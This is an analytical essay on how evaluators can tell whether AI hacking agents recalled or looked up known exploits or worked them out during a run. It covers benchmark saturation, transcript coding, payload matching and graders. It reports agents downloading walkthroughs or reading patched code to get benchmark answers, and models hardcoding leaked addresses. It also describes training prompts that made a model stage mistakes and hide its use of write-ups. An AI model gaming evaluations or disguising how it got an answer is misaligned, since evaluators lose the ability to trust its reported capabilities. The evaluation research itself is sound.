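Models have become much better at hacking since evaluators began using this signal. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports results for 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. The model solved each of them in all ten runs, and Anthropic judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. Epoch AI also considers Cybench essentially saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. The later system card for Claude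 Mythos 5.1 doesn't report Cybench among its hacking evaluations.

Models have also improved on harder tests. In early trials with flaws in Firefox 147, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic built a formal evaluation from those flaws and reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

These pass@1 results only put a rough upper limit on how often a constructed exploit works the first time, because an agent whose first exploit works will normally complete the run. A model that solved a tenth of the tasks couldn't have had a first-time success rate much above a tenth, but the rate could be almost anything for a model that solves nearly all of them. Recall may also have contributed to the scores, since many Cybench write-ups are online.

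The rate also depends on the set-up. In Milner and colleagues' experiment, the median model recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs. They capped spending at $3 per attempt, and in at least one run the agent couldn't reach the target. An evaluator therefore needs a rate measured with the same model, tools and budget. The most direct way to get one is to count immediate successes on comparable tasks with no published solution.

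Such a figure won't stay accurate for long. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled about every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

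Arbitrary details, though, are still evidence of recall when the agent is more skilled. Suppose an agent's first exploit names a table that ends in a random string, and the agent hasn't read the file that defines the database. Skill couldn't supply that string. If a reader finds such a detail in 30% of recalled runs, and in 1% of constructed runs because they overlooked its source, finding one raises the probability of recall from 20% to 88%. These numbers are also illustrative, but an increase this large is why an evaluator should spend more time on what the first exploit contained than on whether it worked.

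### Why a slow, failing run may still involve recall

Milner and colleagues describe a run by DeepSeek V4 Pro on an InterCode-CTF task called msc_7. The agent realised that a linked program would probably reveal the flag through its help option. It tried repeatedly to download the program, but the network couldn't find the host. It then searched the local files and found only empty ones. The part of the agent that carries out commands then described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag without having run the program. A check based on the number of steps or tokens could easily have classified this run as honest work.

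In msc_7, the agent recalled the exploit only after earlier attempts had failed. A remembered exploit can also cause failures, as in the repair run on the invented recipe site, where the payload was for an earlier version. Some published exploits are unreliable even against the right version. An exploit that only just met Google's 80% threshold for V8 exploits would still fail on nearly one attempt in five.

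Other failures are unrelated to the attack itself. *CyberEvolver* lists badly quoted payloads among its agents' common errors. The shell changes the text of these payloads before it reaches the target, so a model could remember an exploit perfectly and still need six attempts to get it through. If those attempts differ only in their quotation marks, they are evidence that the agent had trouble with the shell, but they don't help determine whether it recalled the exploit or worked it out.

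## Testing hypotheses and recovering from errors as signs of exploration

Failed attempts are better evidence of exploration when the agent learns something about the target from them. An agent that has to work out an exploit will usually guess how the target behaves, try something that could prove the guess wrong, and use the result to choose its next step. An agent replaying a remembered exploit doesn't need to do this. CyberEvolver relies on this difference when it treats adjustments after errors as evidence against memorized answers. The inference holds only if readers can tell testing from persistence and agents don't go through the steps of testing out of habit.

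### What counts as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test in a transcript has three parts: a stated or implied guess about the target, an action whose result could refute the guess, and a later action that depends on the result. The third part is easy to overlook because an informative output can look like a finding even if the agent ignored it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on tasks other than hacking. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

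A reader could code a possible test in five steps:

1. Write down the guess as one sentence about the target. If the agent didn't state it, infer it only if the action would be pointless otherwise, and mark it "implied".
2. Before reading the output, write down a result that would count against the guess. If no result would, the action isn't a test.
3. Read the output and record whether it supports the guess, counts against it or does neither.
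4. Look for a later action that the agent would probably not have taken if the result had been different. If there is none, the agent didn't use the result.
5. List the new details in that later action and find where in the outputs each one came from.

An episode that passes the first four steps is a test, and the fifth step indicates how strong it is as evidence. This procedure is a proposal, and agreement between readers who use it has not been measured.

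Suppose a website converts documents and lets visitors name the converted file. The server deletes one punctuation mark from the name, then pastes the rest into a shell command. Two agents get the flag.

| | Testing run | Trying run |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | The name ends up in a shell command (stated) | The same (implied) |
| First action | Sends a name that would delay the reply by five seconds if the guess is right | Sends a name from a well-known list that would print the flag |
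| Output | An immediate reply, showing the name with one punctuation mark missing | An error |
| Next action | Repeats the delay with a different punctuation mark | Sends the next name on the list |
| Output | A reply after five seconds | An error |
| Rest of the run | Asks for the flag in the same way and gets it | Gets three more errors, then the flag |

In the testing run, the immediate reply counts against the guess, but it could also mean that the name didn't reach the shell intact. The missing punctuation mark points to the second explanation, so the agent keeps the guess and changes the mark. In the trying run, each name could fail, so the episode passes the first three steps but not the fourth, because the agent would have sent the next name whatever the error was. A quick check is to shuffle the attempts, because only the trying run makes as much sense in any order.

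The closest published rule may be the one in *PrefixGuard* (2026), which covers failed runs on tasks other than hacking. It defines "repeated unsuccessful repair" as at least two corrective attempts followed by evidence that the same issue persisted. AI agents reviewed the runs and found this behaviour in 119 of 500 failures. AgentLens, a study of coding agents cited in *Failure as a Process* (2026), found that many passing runs also relied on brittle trial and error.

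Two attempts can look different and still rest on the same guess. *TEC* (2026) compared how people and models searched for answers and retried after errors. People's new queries moved away from the original question in meaning, while the models changed little more than the wording. The best model tested was GPT-4o-mini, so current agents may do better. Readers should still compare what two attempts assume about the target, not just how they are written.

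An agent that gives up on a guess hasn't refuted it either, so a reader should code the guess as abandoned. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) made two open-weight models keep working on ExploitBench after they had tried to stop. In summaries of their own progress, the models sometimes declared a capability impossible. In the cases the team compared, DeepSeek-V4-Flash later achieved the capability it had declared impossible 10.6% of the time, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did so 13.7% of the time.

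### Three kinds of error recovery

Agents recover from many errors without testing anything about the vulnerability, so a count of errors and fixes means little until a reader has sorted them.

The most routine kind of error recovery is repairing tools or the environment, such as installing a missing package, correcting a script's syntax, or getting a program to compile. It is almost no evidence for or against recall, because an agent that remembers an exploit word for word still needs a working Python installation. These repairs can also fill most of a transcript. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that tended to use up all 120 of its attempts to build a software environment without learning from the repeated build errors. A run like that is full of failures, but none of them concern the target's weaknesses.

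When an agent adjusts a remembered exploit to a new version, its initial mistake is evidence of recall. In the repair run on the invented recipe site, the agent's first payload had four columns, which was correct for the older version. An agent working from the source code might have miscounted, but it would have had no particular reason to arrive at four. When an exploit fails, a reader should therefore check whether its wrong details would have been correct for another version or target.

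The third kind, revising the theory of the vulnerability, is the best evidence against recall of a complete exploit. The agent starts with one theory of how a flaw works, gets a result that doesn't fit, and forms a new theory that explains both that result and what it sees next. For example, it might assume that a login page fails to check passwords, find that the page does check them, and then notice that the password-reset page accepts anybody's account number. An agent that remembered the exploit would have had no reason to start at the login page. However, the agent in this example may have remembered a different flaw in the same product.

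These kinds can follow one another within a few lines, so each recovery should get its own label. For example, an agent may fix its script, discover that its payload was for an older version, and only then realise that the developers have patched the flaw it had in mind.

### Successful runs on CyberGym-E2E

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fuller published descriptions of how hacking agents explore. The benchmark covers 920 past vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. In its end-to-end version, the agent gets a project's source code and has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and patch the flaw. The team examined 200 randomly chosen runs by Claude Opus 4.5.

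A typical successful run had five phases. The agent took keywords such as function names and file paths from a description of the vulnerability, then searched the code for them. It analysed the vulnerable code to learn what would trigger the flaw, wrote a first input meant to crash the program, and refined that input using feedback from a validation script. The first input tests the analysis, since a failure to crash the program is evidence against the analysis. Refinement counts as further testing if the agent bases each new input on the previous failure.

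Two things in the benchmark's instructions limit what we can infer from these phases. The end-to-end prompt contains no description of the vulnerability, so it isn't clear what the agents were reading in the first phase. If they had a description, they deserve less credit for locating the flaw. The prompt also instructs the agent to run the validation script, to analyse and fix any input that doesn't cause a crash, and to test as often as necessary, so running the script shows only that the agent followed instructions. Refinement is still some evidence of exploration, because an agent that remembered a working input would pass the first check and have nothing to refine.

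The team's example is a run on GraphicsMagick, a program for processing images. The agent browsed the code, used a text search to find the function that reads MNG files (an animated relative of PNG), and followed the vulnerable code through several source files. It then built a small malformed image that made the program overrun a block of memory, all within 23 steps. The published account describes repeated refinement of the patch but doesn't mention a wrong guess about the flaw. Under the coding procedure above, this is careful source reading with one successful test. That fits an exploit worked out during the task well, but it would also fit an agent that vaguely remembered which function was at fault. However, Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between flaws disclosed before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

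They sort the failures into three patterns but don't give counts. Some agents found the right region of code but couldn't trace how an input would reach the flaw, or lacked specialist knowledge, such as cryptography. Others filled their context window or gave up after a few failed hypotheses. A third group, like the run that succeeded by luck, produced arbitrary inputs and didn't use the feedback, often because they hadn't understood the code.

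Agents that failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again on a fresh attempt, because they tended to repeat similar mistakes. Giving Opus 4.5 a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed raised its success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. When several independent runs start with the same wrong guess, it probably comes from the model's training or the task's wording. A reader who saw only one of those runs might mistake the guess for spontaneous exploration.

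### What failed runs add

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* contains the clearest cases of remembered knowledge misleading agents. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave three agents 24 reverse-engineering challenges from 2025 competitions. They describe the work as a loop in which the agent observes the program, updates its hypotheses and plans the next action. Two people labelled the failures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The agents repeatedly favoured patterns common in training data, trusted their observations too much, lost earlier evidence in long runs, and persisted with failing plans.

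In the GATTA challenge, the program used the structure of a published cipher, XTEA, with constants that resembled those of other ciphers. In several runs, the agent concluded that the program was using TEA or ChaCha20 and kept testing on that wrong assumption. In another challenge, the organisers had altered a program that runs WebAssembly, a standard format for compiled code, so that the usual numeric codes stood for different instructions. The agents relied on the standard meanings, and all of them failed. Like the four-column payload, these mistakes reveal recall, but the agents were remembering a public standard rather than an exploit, so the mistakes indicate technique-level recall at most.

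The team also saw agents explain away evidence that contradicted an early interpretation. In a challenge with a decoy function that the program never ran, several agents analysed the decoy and derived a wrong solution from it. Because an agent can run an experiment, get a result that refutes its hypothesis and carry on as before, the coding procedure requires a later action that depends on the result.

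Agents seem to test badly when they are stuck, whether or not they remember a solution, so a run without real tests doesn't suggest recall. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested two models on 28 challenges from competitions held after both were trained, so the agents are very unlikely to have known the solutions. In one run, Claude Code triggered the flaw correctly but in doing so damaged the program's records of which memory was free. Everything it tried afterwards failed, and it kept retrying the same approach without finding the cause. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) also reports CTF agents that repeated failing commands or started over several times.

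Fujiwara and colleagues also identify the step in a run that is likely to give the best evidence, which is obtaining a memory address. Modern operating systems load a program at random memory addresses each time it starts, so an exploit often has to make the program reveal an address before it can take control. Across the 28 challenges, Claude Code found the vulnerability in 27 and obtained an address in 15, while OpenAI's Codex CLI found the vulnerability in 26 and obtained an address in 18. In one run, Codex CLI gained control of where the program would jump next without first learning an address, so the program crashed. A memorized payload with fixed addresses would fail at the same point.

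There will be fewer failures to study as agents improve. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older and a newer system for breaking into test machines. It analyses stalled runs only for the older system, because every trial of the newer one in the comparison succeeded.

### Exploration as a learned style

The main objection to relying on these signs is that a model can learn to look exploratory. Developers train agents on transcripts of earlier runs, and a model trained on transcripts full of wrong turns may take wrong turns itself, even when it recognises the task.

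At least one team has deliberately generated transcripts with staged mistakes and changes of plan. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train hacking agents on past CTF challenges whose servers no longer existed, so they had one copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 act as the competitor and another act as the computer's terminal. The terminal copy had access to a write-up and the flag, and made up the output of each command. In the competitor's prompt, the team told it to make mistakes "on purpose", to pretend that the task was unfamiliar, and to present any hint from the terminal as its own idea. They warned that it would fail if the run took fewer than ten steps. They also suggested submitting wrong flags several times and supplied phrases for changing course, such as "Hmmmm, I think I should change the plan because". The terminal's prompt lists realistic error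 messages.

According to the paper's method description, the competitor never saw the write-up, but the printed prompt refers to the write-up as guidance and forbids the model to mention it. If the competitor did have it, the exploration in these transcripts was largely staged. Even if it didn't, the prompt required some of the mistakes, and no real computer produced the errors.

Zhuo and colleagues trained open-weight models on 9,464 of these transcripts, and the models got better at real challenges. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average solve rate rose from 22.0% to 33.4%, and the share of runs in which it repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 17.4% to 7.4%. Training on more direct transcripts, which a model had written in a single pass with few errors, had the opposite effect. The 8-billion-parameter model got stuck in 73.9% of its NYU-CTF runs and solved none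 of the challenges, compared with 21.1% stuck and 6.3% solved after training on the two-sided version. The two sets of transcripts differed in more than their errors, but the comparison suggests that the learned habit of recovering from errors helps models solve challenges. A model can learn both a useful way of recovering from failure and a misleading way of talking about it from the same data.

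In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, the same team (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on runs in real environments. They set up 658 working challenges, so the errors in these transcripts were genuine, but any guidance from write-ups was hidden. For the 150 challenges with a matching write-up, about 23% of the total, the team could add one to the prompt with the flag removed. They told the model to use the write-up's ideas without referring to them, then deleted the write-up from the transcript before training. In a separate comparison, write-ups raised the average number of challenges a model solved from 168 to 217.

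Two of the researchers checked a fifth of the cleaned transcripts to make sure that the agent's reasoning didn't repeat or paraphrase the write-up. Zhuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the transcripts reflect self-directed problem-solving. That seems too generous, since the check would catch borrowed wording but not an agent that knew from the start which function to open. Such a cleaned transcript has the same form as disguised recall, because the solution came from somewhere the reader can't see but is presented as a discovery.

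Both papers study small open-weight models, and neither is evidence of how Anthropic or OpenAI train theirs. But they show that transcripts of this kind exist and that training on them changes behaviour, which is enough to make exploration a weaker sign that an exploit was constructed. For illustration, suppose an evaluator puts the chance of recall at 20%, and 90% of constructed runs contain at least one apparent test. If 30% of recalled runs do too, seeing one lowers the chance of recall to about 8%. If a learned style raises that 30% to 80%, seeing one lowers the chance only to about 18%.

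### Features that are harder to imitate

Under this objection, expressions of surprise, announced changes of plan, wrong flags, and the number of steps or errors provide almost no evidence of exploration. A model can produce any of these whether or not it already knows the exploit, and its stated reasoning can be unreliable even without such training.

In a real evaluation, unlike in *Cyber-Zero*, the model doesn't write the target's replies. If an action contains a value unique to the run, such as a random memory address or a fresh session token, and that value first appeared in an earlier output, the agent must have taken it from the target. Evaluators can create such values. Fujiwara and colleagues generated a random flag for each challenge, and the CTF-Dojo team varied port numbers and file paths between runs and regenerated flags where the challenge allowed it.

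An action that depends on a value unique to the run rules out a remembered flag or fixed payload, but not a remembered procedure. A published exploit for a program with random addresses normally includes a step that reads one address and calculates the others from it, and a script recalled in full would carry out that step with the new values. The reader therefore has to look at the calculation, which usually adds or subtracts a fixed distance that depends on how the program was compiled. If the script contained the right distance before the agent had examined the program, the agent may have remembered it. If the agent measured the distance in a debugger, or if the evaluator had compiled a new version with different distances, the agent is much more likely to have worked out the exploit during the task.

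Corrections are also hard to fake when their content comes from the error. An agent that stages a mistake already knows the answer, so its correction may contain details that no output supplied. For example, it may use the exact name of a table after an error that showed only that the query had failed. The last step of the coding procedure is meant to catch such details. In the testing run, by contrast, the agent changed the punctuation mark after the page had shown that the server deleted the first one. A model that knew the answer could wait for such a clue before using what it knew, but it would have to keep its timing consistent with the outputs throughout the run, which is much harder than adding a few staged mistakes.

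Hypothesis testing and error recovery are most common late in a run, when the agent is fitting an attack to the target. An agent could remember exactly where a flaw is and still work out the addresses and tokens during the run. As evidence that the agent found the flaw itself, a reader needs earlier tests in which it suspected one part of the program, got a result that ruled that part out, and used the result to decide where to look next.

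## Known payloads and published solutions in the transcript

When someone has already published an exploit for the target, a reader can compare it with what the agent sent. A close match suggests that the agent reused the published work, either from memory or by looking it up during the run. But people who attack the same flaw independently often write similar payloads, because the flaw limits what will work. A match is therefore stronger evidence of reuse when it involves details that an author could easily have chosen differently.

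### Comparing a payload with a published exploit

The simplest method is to search for exact strings. The reader gathers public exploits for the flaw and any write-ups of the task, then looks for long stretches of text that also appear in the agent's commands and scripts. This finds verbatim copies, but it can miss a copy if the agent renames variables or turns a Python script into a shell command, even when the agent isn't trying to avoid detection.

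Normalising the code catches more of these. The reader decodes any encoded text, removes comments and spacing, replaces variable names with neutral labels, and compares the operations and their order. But this also makes independent exploits look more alike, because names and comments are among the few things their authors chose freely. It therefore makes sense to compare the code both before and after normalising.

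Suppose the agent's payload for Larder, the invented recipe site, shares five details with a published exploit. The reader then has to work out why the published exploit contains each one.

| Shared detail | Why the published exploit contains it | What the match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Five columns | The site's own query returns five. | Very little, if the agent had read the query |
| A comment mark that cuts off the rest of the query | Many SQL injection payloads use one. | Very little |
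| The name of the table of administrator notes | Larder's developers chose it. | Knowledge of Larder, from memory or from its source code |
| The word "marmalade" as a label for the stolen data | The exploit's author happened to pick it. | Reuse of this exploit |
| An extra request to the home page that does nothing useful | The author left it in after testing. | Reuse, unless the agent makes such requests everywhere |

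Constants need the same treatment. Lee and Brumley found many ExploitBench submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and their main example is 0x12345678. Programmers often use such numbers as placeholders, so finding the same one in a published exploit would be almost no evidence of recall. The distance between two objects in memory is much more specific, but anyone who measured it carefully in the same build would get the same answer.

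The evidence may be in a failed attempt, as it was with the four-column payload in the repair run. *Automation-Exploit* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating hacking agents, warns that a memorised fixed offset will crash a target whose memory layout has changed. A copied constant may therefore appear only in an earlier script.

Even an unusual string may have a source other than a published solution. One target in *Automation-Exploit* was a training machine named after the television series *Mr. Robot*. The agent got past its login with a list of candidate passwords based on information about the series from the model's training. A write-up of the machine would presumably contain the same password, but a fan of the series could also have guessed it, so a match with the write-up wouldn't show that the agent had memorised it.

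### Why a match needs a baseline

Unrelated exploits can share many steps. Wang and colleagues describe an ExploitGym run in which GPT-5.4 attacked a V8 flaw that first became known in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The agent turned a five-line test input into a way of reading memory. It then read a library address from a table of function pointers, calculated where the library was loaded, and called the library function that runs shell commands. Many published exploits for other programs end in much the same way, so comparing the order of operations would turn up many matches, even though the model is very unlikely to have seen an exploit for this flaw.

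To tell a common idiom from a copied choice, a reader needs to know how often each shared detail appears in solutions to the same task by people or models that hadn't seen the published exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that 45 of 50 such solutions use the same comment mark, and so do nearly all copies. Finding that mark is then almost no evidence of copying. If none of the 50 uses the word "marmalade", the true rate is probably below about 6%, the upper 95% limit for zero cases in 50. If 60% of agents that recalled the exploit would keep the word, a match is at least ten times as likely under recall as under construction, and it raises a 20% chance of recall to at least 71%.

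A reader shouldn't multiply such ratios together for every shared detail, since several details may come from one template. Checking a payload against more published exploits also makes a coincidental match more likely. If the payload has a 1% chance of sharing an odd detail with any one unrelated exploit, and the reader checks it against 100 of them, the chance of at least one coincidence is 63%. Limiting the search to exploits for the same flaw avoids most of this problem.

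Independent solutions are hard to find once a write-up is public, because later solvers may have read it. The best candidates are solutions that teams wrote during the original competition, before the first write-up appeared. An agent without internet access also can't have copied exploits published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the rate at which its payloads match them can be used to estimate how often matches arise by chance.

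### Agents have favourite attacks

The baseline should include other work by the same agent, because an agent may use a familiar attack regardless of the target. *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on three vulnerable web applications and let them choose how to attack. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The study sorted their recorded web requests into ten attack families, using fixed rules instead of the agents' own descriptions.

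Over 36 sessions each, the Kimi and Gemini agents chose SQL injection most often. The GLM agent preferred attacks on login checks, while the Claude and Codex agents most often looked for exposed information. The mix of attacks differed less between prompts (average divergence 0.038) than between agents (0.054), on a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. A classifier given only these patterns identified the agent 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

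The agents did not always favour the attacks that worked best. Codex devoted 31.5% of its attack requests to looking for exposed information, a larger share than any other agent gave to a single attack family, yet it had the lowest average success rate. In 450 further sessions, Lim and colleagues told the agents to focus on a particular family. The agents followed this instruction more closely when they already favoured that family (a rank correlation of 0.53), but how closely they followed it was not significantly related to how well the family had worked before.

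If a write-up uses SQL injection and a Gemini agent opens with SQL injection, the agent may only be doing what it usually does. Similarly, the Claude agent tried an average of 7.8 of the ten families in each session, so the family used in any given write-up would probably appear in its transcript anyway.

These results concern broad families of attack and don't measure how often an agent repeats the same file names, labels or filler text. A reader can check that by searching the model's runs on unrelated targets. If "marmalade" appears in those too, the word is a habit of the model and not a sign that it remembered the Larder exploit. The published exploit could contain the word for the same reason, if its author wrote it with the same model. Lim and colleagues don't identify where the attack preferences come from. Training on write-ups is one possibility, but the preferences would then be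 technique-level recall at most.

### Remembered or looked up

A match with a published exploit doesn't show how the agent obtained it, so the reader looks for where the distinctive detail first appears in the transcript. If it first appears in a downloaded page, the agent looked it up. If it first appears in a file the evaluator left in the sandbox, it was an exposed answer. If it appears in the agent's own command or reasoning before it appears in any output, and the baseline makes coincidence unlikely, the model probably remembered it.

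The clearest published cases of lookup come from CAISI's review of its Cybench logs. In one, GPT-5 used a command-line tool to download walkthroughs of the challenge and searched them for text in the flag's format. The output contained the flag, and the agent submitted it in its next turn. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a Cybench task with an online solution, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models it checked. Human reviewers confirmed each instance. The number of runs varied between models, so the counts aren't rates, and CAISI acknowledges that its search may have missed some cases.

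Flag guessing was much more common, and it never worked. All 14 models in that part of the review tried it on at least one task, typically by combining words or clues from the challenge prompt, and some guessed in most of their attempts. A correct flag that no earlier output supports is therefore unlikely to be a lucky guess.

An agent can also look up a published solution while appearing to do routine setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair bugs in open-source software, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. In two instances, o3 used newer versions of a library to see how its developers had fixed the bug. One of its methods was to install the latest release and read the source code. A hacking agent could do the same with a patched program to learn where the flaw was. A reader who searches the transcript only for website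 visits would miss this.

CAISI distinguishes finding a solution during the run from having benchmark data in the model's training set. It notes that a model can find a solution during the run even when the task is newer than the model. A knowledge cutoff therefore does not prevent lookup. Researchers had argued over this point in 2024.

### The 2024 dispute over GPT-4

Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in real software (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). They gave the agent the public description of each flaw and up to five attempts. It exploited 13 of the 15, although only 40% of its individual runs succeeded. Nine other models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. Eleven of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of those.

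The security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal that month, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which pointed out that the agent's tools included web search. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all simple and linked from the flaws' entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In his view, GPT-4 had been joining up existing code, which is useful automation but not evidence that it could develop exploits. The agent failed on only two of the 15 flaws, so at least nine of its 13 successes involved a flaw with a public exploit.

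The results without the descriptions are consistent with both accounts. GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, and Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But an agent given a description learns what to search for online as well as where the flaw is. Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, and exploited only one of them. One would expect it to exploit more if it needed only the location. However, the sample is tiny, and an agent that has used most of its context window to find a flaw has less of it left for the exploit.

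Rohlf also tried giving GPT-4 only a description, apparently of CVE-2024-21626, a flaw that lets a program escape from its container. The attempt failed because the description omitted a particular file descriptor, the number by which a program refers to an open file, which the public exploits include. With a transcript, a reader could have checked whether such a number first appeared in a search result, in output from the target or in the agent's own command. That wouldn't necessarily have shown whether the agent recalled it, because file descriptors are usually small numbers and an agent with a live target can try several.

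Fang and colleagues hadn't released any transcripts. They withheld the prompt for ethical reasons but offered it on request, and Rohlf objected that the code and model outputs were missing too. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the paper showed "no real evidence". Daniel Kang, one of its authors, told The Register that GPT-4 "can actually autonomously carry out the steps to perform certain exploits", in remarks quoted on Slashdot. That may well be true, but an agent can carry out steps without working them out itself, for example after reading them on a web page.

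Rohlf was right that the published evidence couldn't show that GPT-4 had devised the exploits. But the "No" in the title went too far, because an agent that could have found a published exploit didn't necessarily find it.

The Illinois group's next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), used teams of agents that didn't receive the descriptions. According to *AutoPentest* (2025), the researchers also made sure that the agents couldn't search for the CVE online, and the success rate was 53% over five attempts. These controls address lookup but don't show what the model remembered.

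Later results contradict Rohlf's broader doubt that models can develop exploits. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes two agents that built exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. There was no public exploit for that flaw for them to copy. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws. These results come from much stronger models than GPT-4, so they can't establish what GPT-4 did in 2024.

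### An agent judge and a randomised grader

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both date from May 2026. ExploitGym restricts lookup much more tightly than the 2024 study did, because its agents can reach only approved sites for installing packages and build tools. The two benchmarks deal differently with exploits the model may have remembered.

In ExploitGym, a second AI agent judges whether a captured flag counts as a success. It receives the full transcript, the task materials and every file the first agent produced. Wang and colleagues designed it to reject runs that succeeded through an unrelated shortcut, such as reproducing a known public exploit. They argue that a single automatic query to a model wouldn't be enough, because this decision takes several steps of searching and reasoning.

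Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between Claude Mythos Preview's 226 flags and its 157 successes mainly to agents finding other flaws. Cheng and colleagues, whose company ran the Mythos Preview trials, also attribute the extra flags to attacks on unintended flaws. The gap therefore shouldn't be read as 69 recalled exploits, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many runs, if any, the judge rejected for copying.

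To validate the judge, two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 59 successful runs according to whether the exploit triggered the intended flaw, and dropped one that neither could decide. Of the remaining 58, they labelled 30 "yes" and 28 "no". A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched every label, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 1.00 for the GPT judge and 0.93 for the Claude judge. Both times the Claude judge was wrong, it misclassified an exploit for an unrelated flaw as triggering the intended one.

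Those errors matter for Mythos Preview because only the Claude judge scored its runs. Most other models' runs went to both judges, which agreed on 294 of 313, and human reviewers settled the disagreements. If the Claude judge wrongly accepted Mythos Preview's unintended exploits at the same rate, 2 in 28, about five of the 157 successes would be mistakes. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two errors, but it suggests that nearly all of the 157 used the intended flaw.

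The validation is much weaker evidence about recall. An agent that replays a public exploit for the intended flaw triggers that flaw, so the researchers would have labelled the run "yes". The judge could miss every such replay and still score 58 out of 58. To recognize replays, the judge would also need public exploits for comparison, but the materials that Wang and colleagues list for it don't include a collection of them. Their best argument against widespread copying is that complete exploits aren't publicly available for most of the benchmark's flaws.

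Lee and Brumley's grader for ExploitBench tests what an exploit can do. They avoid model judges because a judge's opinion can vary with the model behind it. To check whether the exploit can read memory, the grader stores a random number, has the agent's code read that location and checks that the result matches. To check whether the exploit can run code of the attacker's choice, the grader generates a random name that the exploit must give to the program's main thread, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. Each submission goes through three rounds, each with new values and a new memory layout, and must pass all three to earn credit for either capability.

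After the runs, a separate program uses fixed rules to audit the transcripts and scores. In 615 runs without coaching, it found 429 submissions with hardcoded addresses, none of which received credit for them. (Nine models with three runs on each of 41 flaws would make 1,107 such runs, so the audit figures seem to cover only part of the benchmark.) The audit shows that the randomised rounds stopped a common shortcut, but the 429 submissions, like ExploitGym's gap, aren't a count of remembered exploits. Lee and Brumley describe the addresses as leaked or guessed, and an agent can read a leaked address from the target in one test and paste it into the next submission.

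The methods therefore fail in different places.

| What the agent submits | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| A public exploit with fixed addresses | It may capture the flag, since the main results come from runs without address randomisation. The judge is supposed to reject it. | It fails when the memory layout changes. |
| A public exploit that reads its addresses from the target | The judge is supposed to reject it, but its error rate on such cases is unknown. | It can earn full credit. |
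| An exploit for a different flaw in the same program | The judge usually rejects it. | It might earn credit for some capabilities. |

The last entry for ExploitBench is uncertain. Lee and Brumley consider their checks aligned with the intended flaw by design, but they say the memory access tests run on the vulnerable version of V8, which may contain other flaws.

The randomised grader is most useful for testing whether an exploit works. The same submission with the same random values always gets the same score, and an agent can't persuade the grader to pass an exploit that fails. But randomising memory doesn't reveal where an idea came from, and a well-written public exploit already handles random addresses. A judge that reads the transcript can at least notice that an agent named a published exploit or wrote a complete attack before opening the source code. Wang and colleagues' design is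 therefore better suited to detecting recall, although they haven't shown that it does so reliably.

Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks could be used to test the judge directly. They come from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for Linux exploits, where each entry has a working exploit and a detailed write-up. Evaluators could give the judge these exploits, mix in runs in which an agent had deliberately copied one, and measure how many copies the judge caught. They could also compare the agents' own successful payloads with the published code. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview on 12, few enough for people to check the judge's decisions on all the kernelCTF cases by hand.

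## How much weight the agent's own reasoning can bear

A judge that reads the whole transcript may find the agent naming the exploit it is about to copy. The agent will probably do this only in its reasoning trace, the model's written thinking. The trace may not describe what led to an action, so its value as evidence depends on how much of it a reader can check.

### Three things a trace can add

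The examples below are invented and use Larder, the recipe site with the SQL injection flaw. They run from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| What the reasoning contains | Example | What a reader can check | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named source or detail that the task never mentioned | Before opening any file, the agent writes that a write-up of Larder 3 found the notes in a table called pantry_memos. | Whether the table has that name, and whether anything the agent had seen contained it | Recall, strongly |
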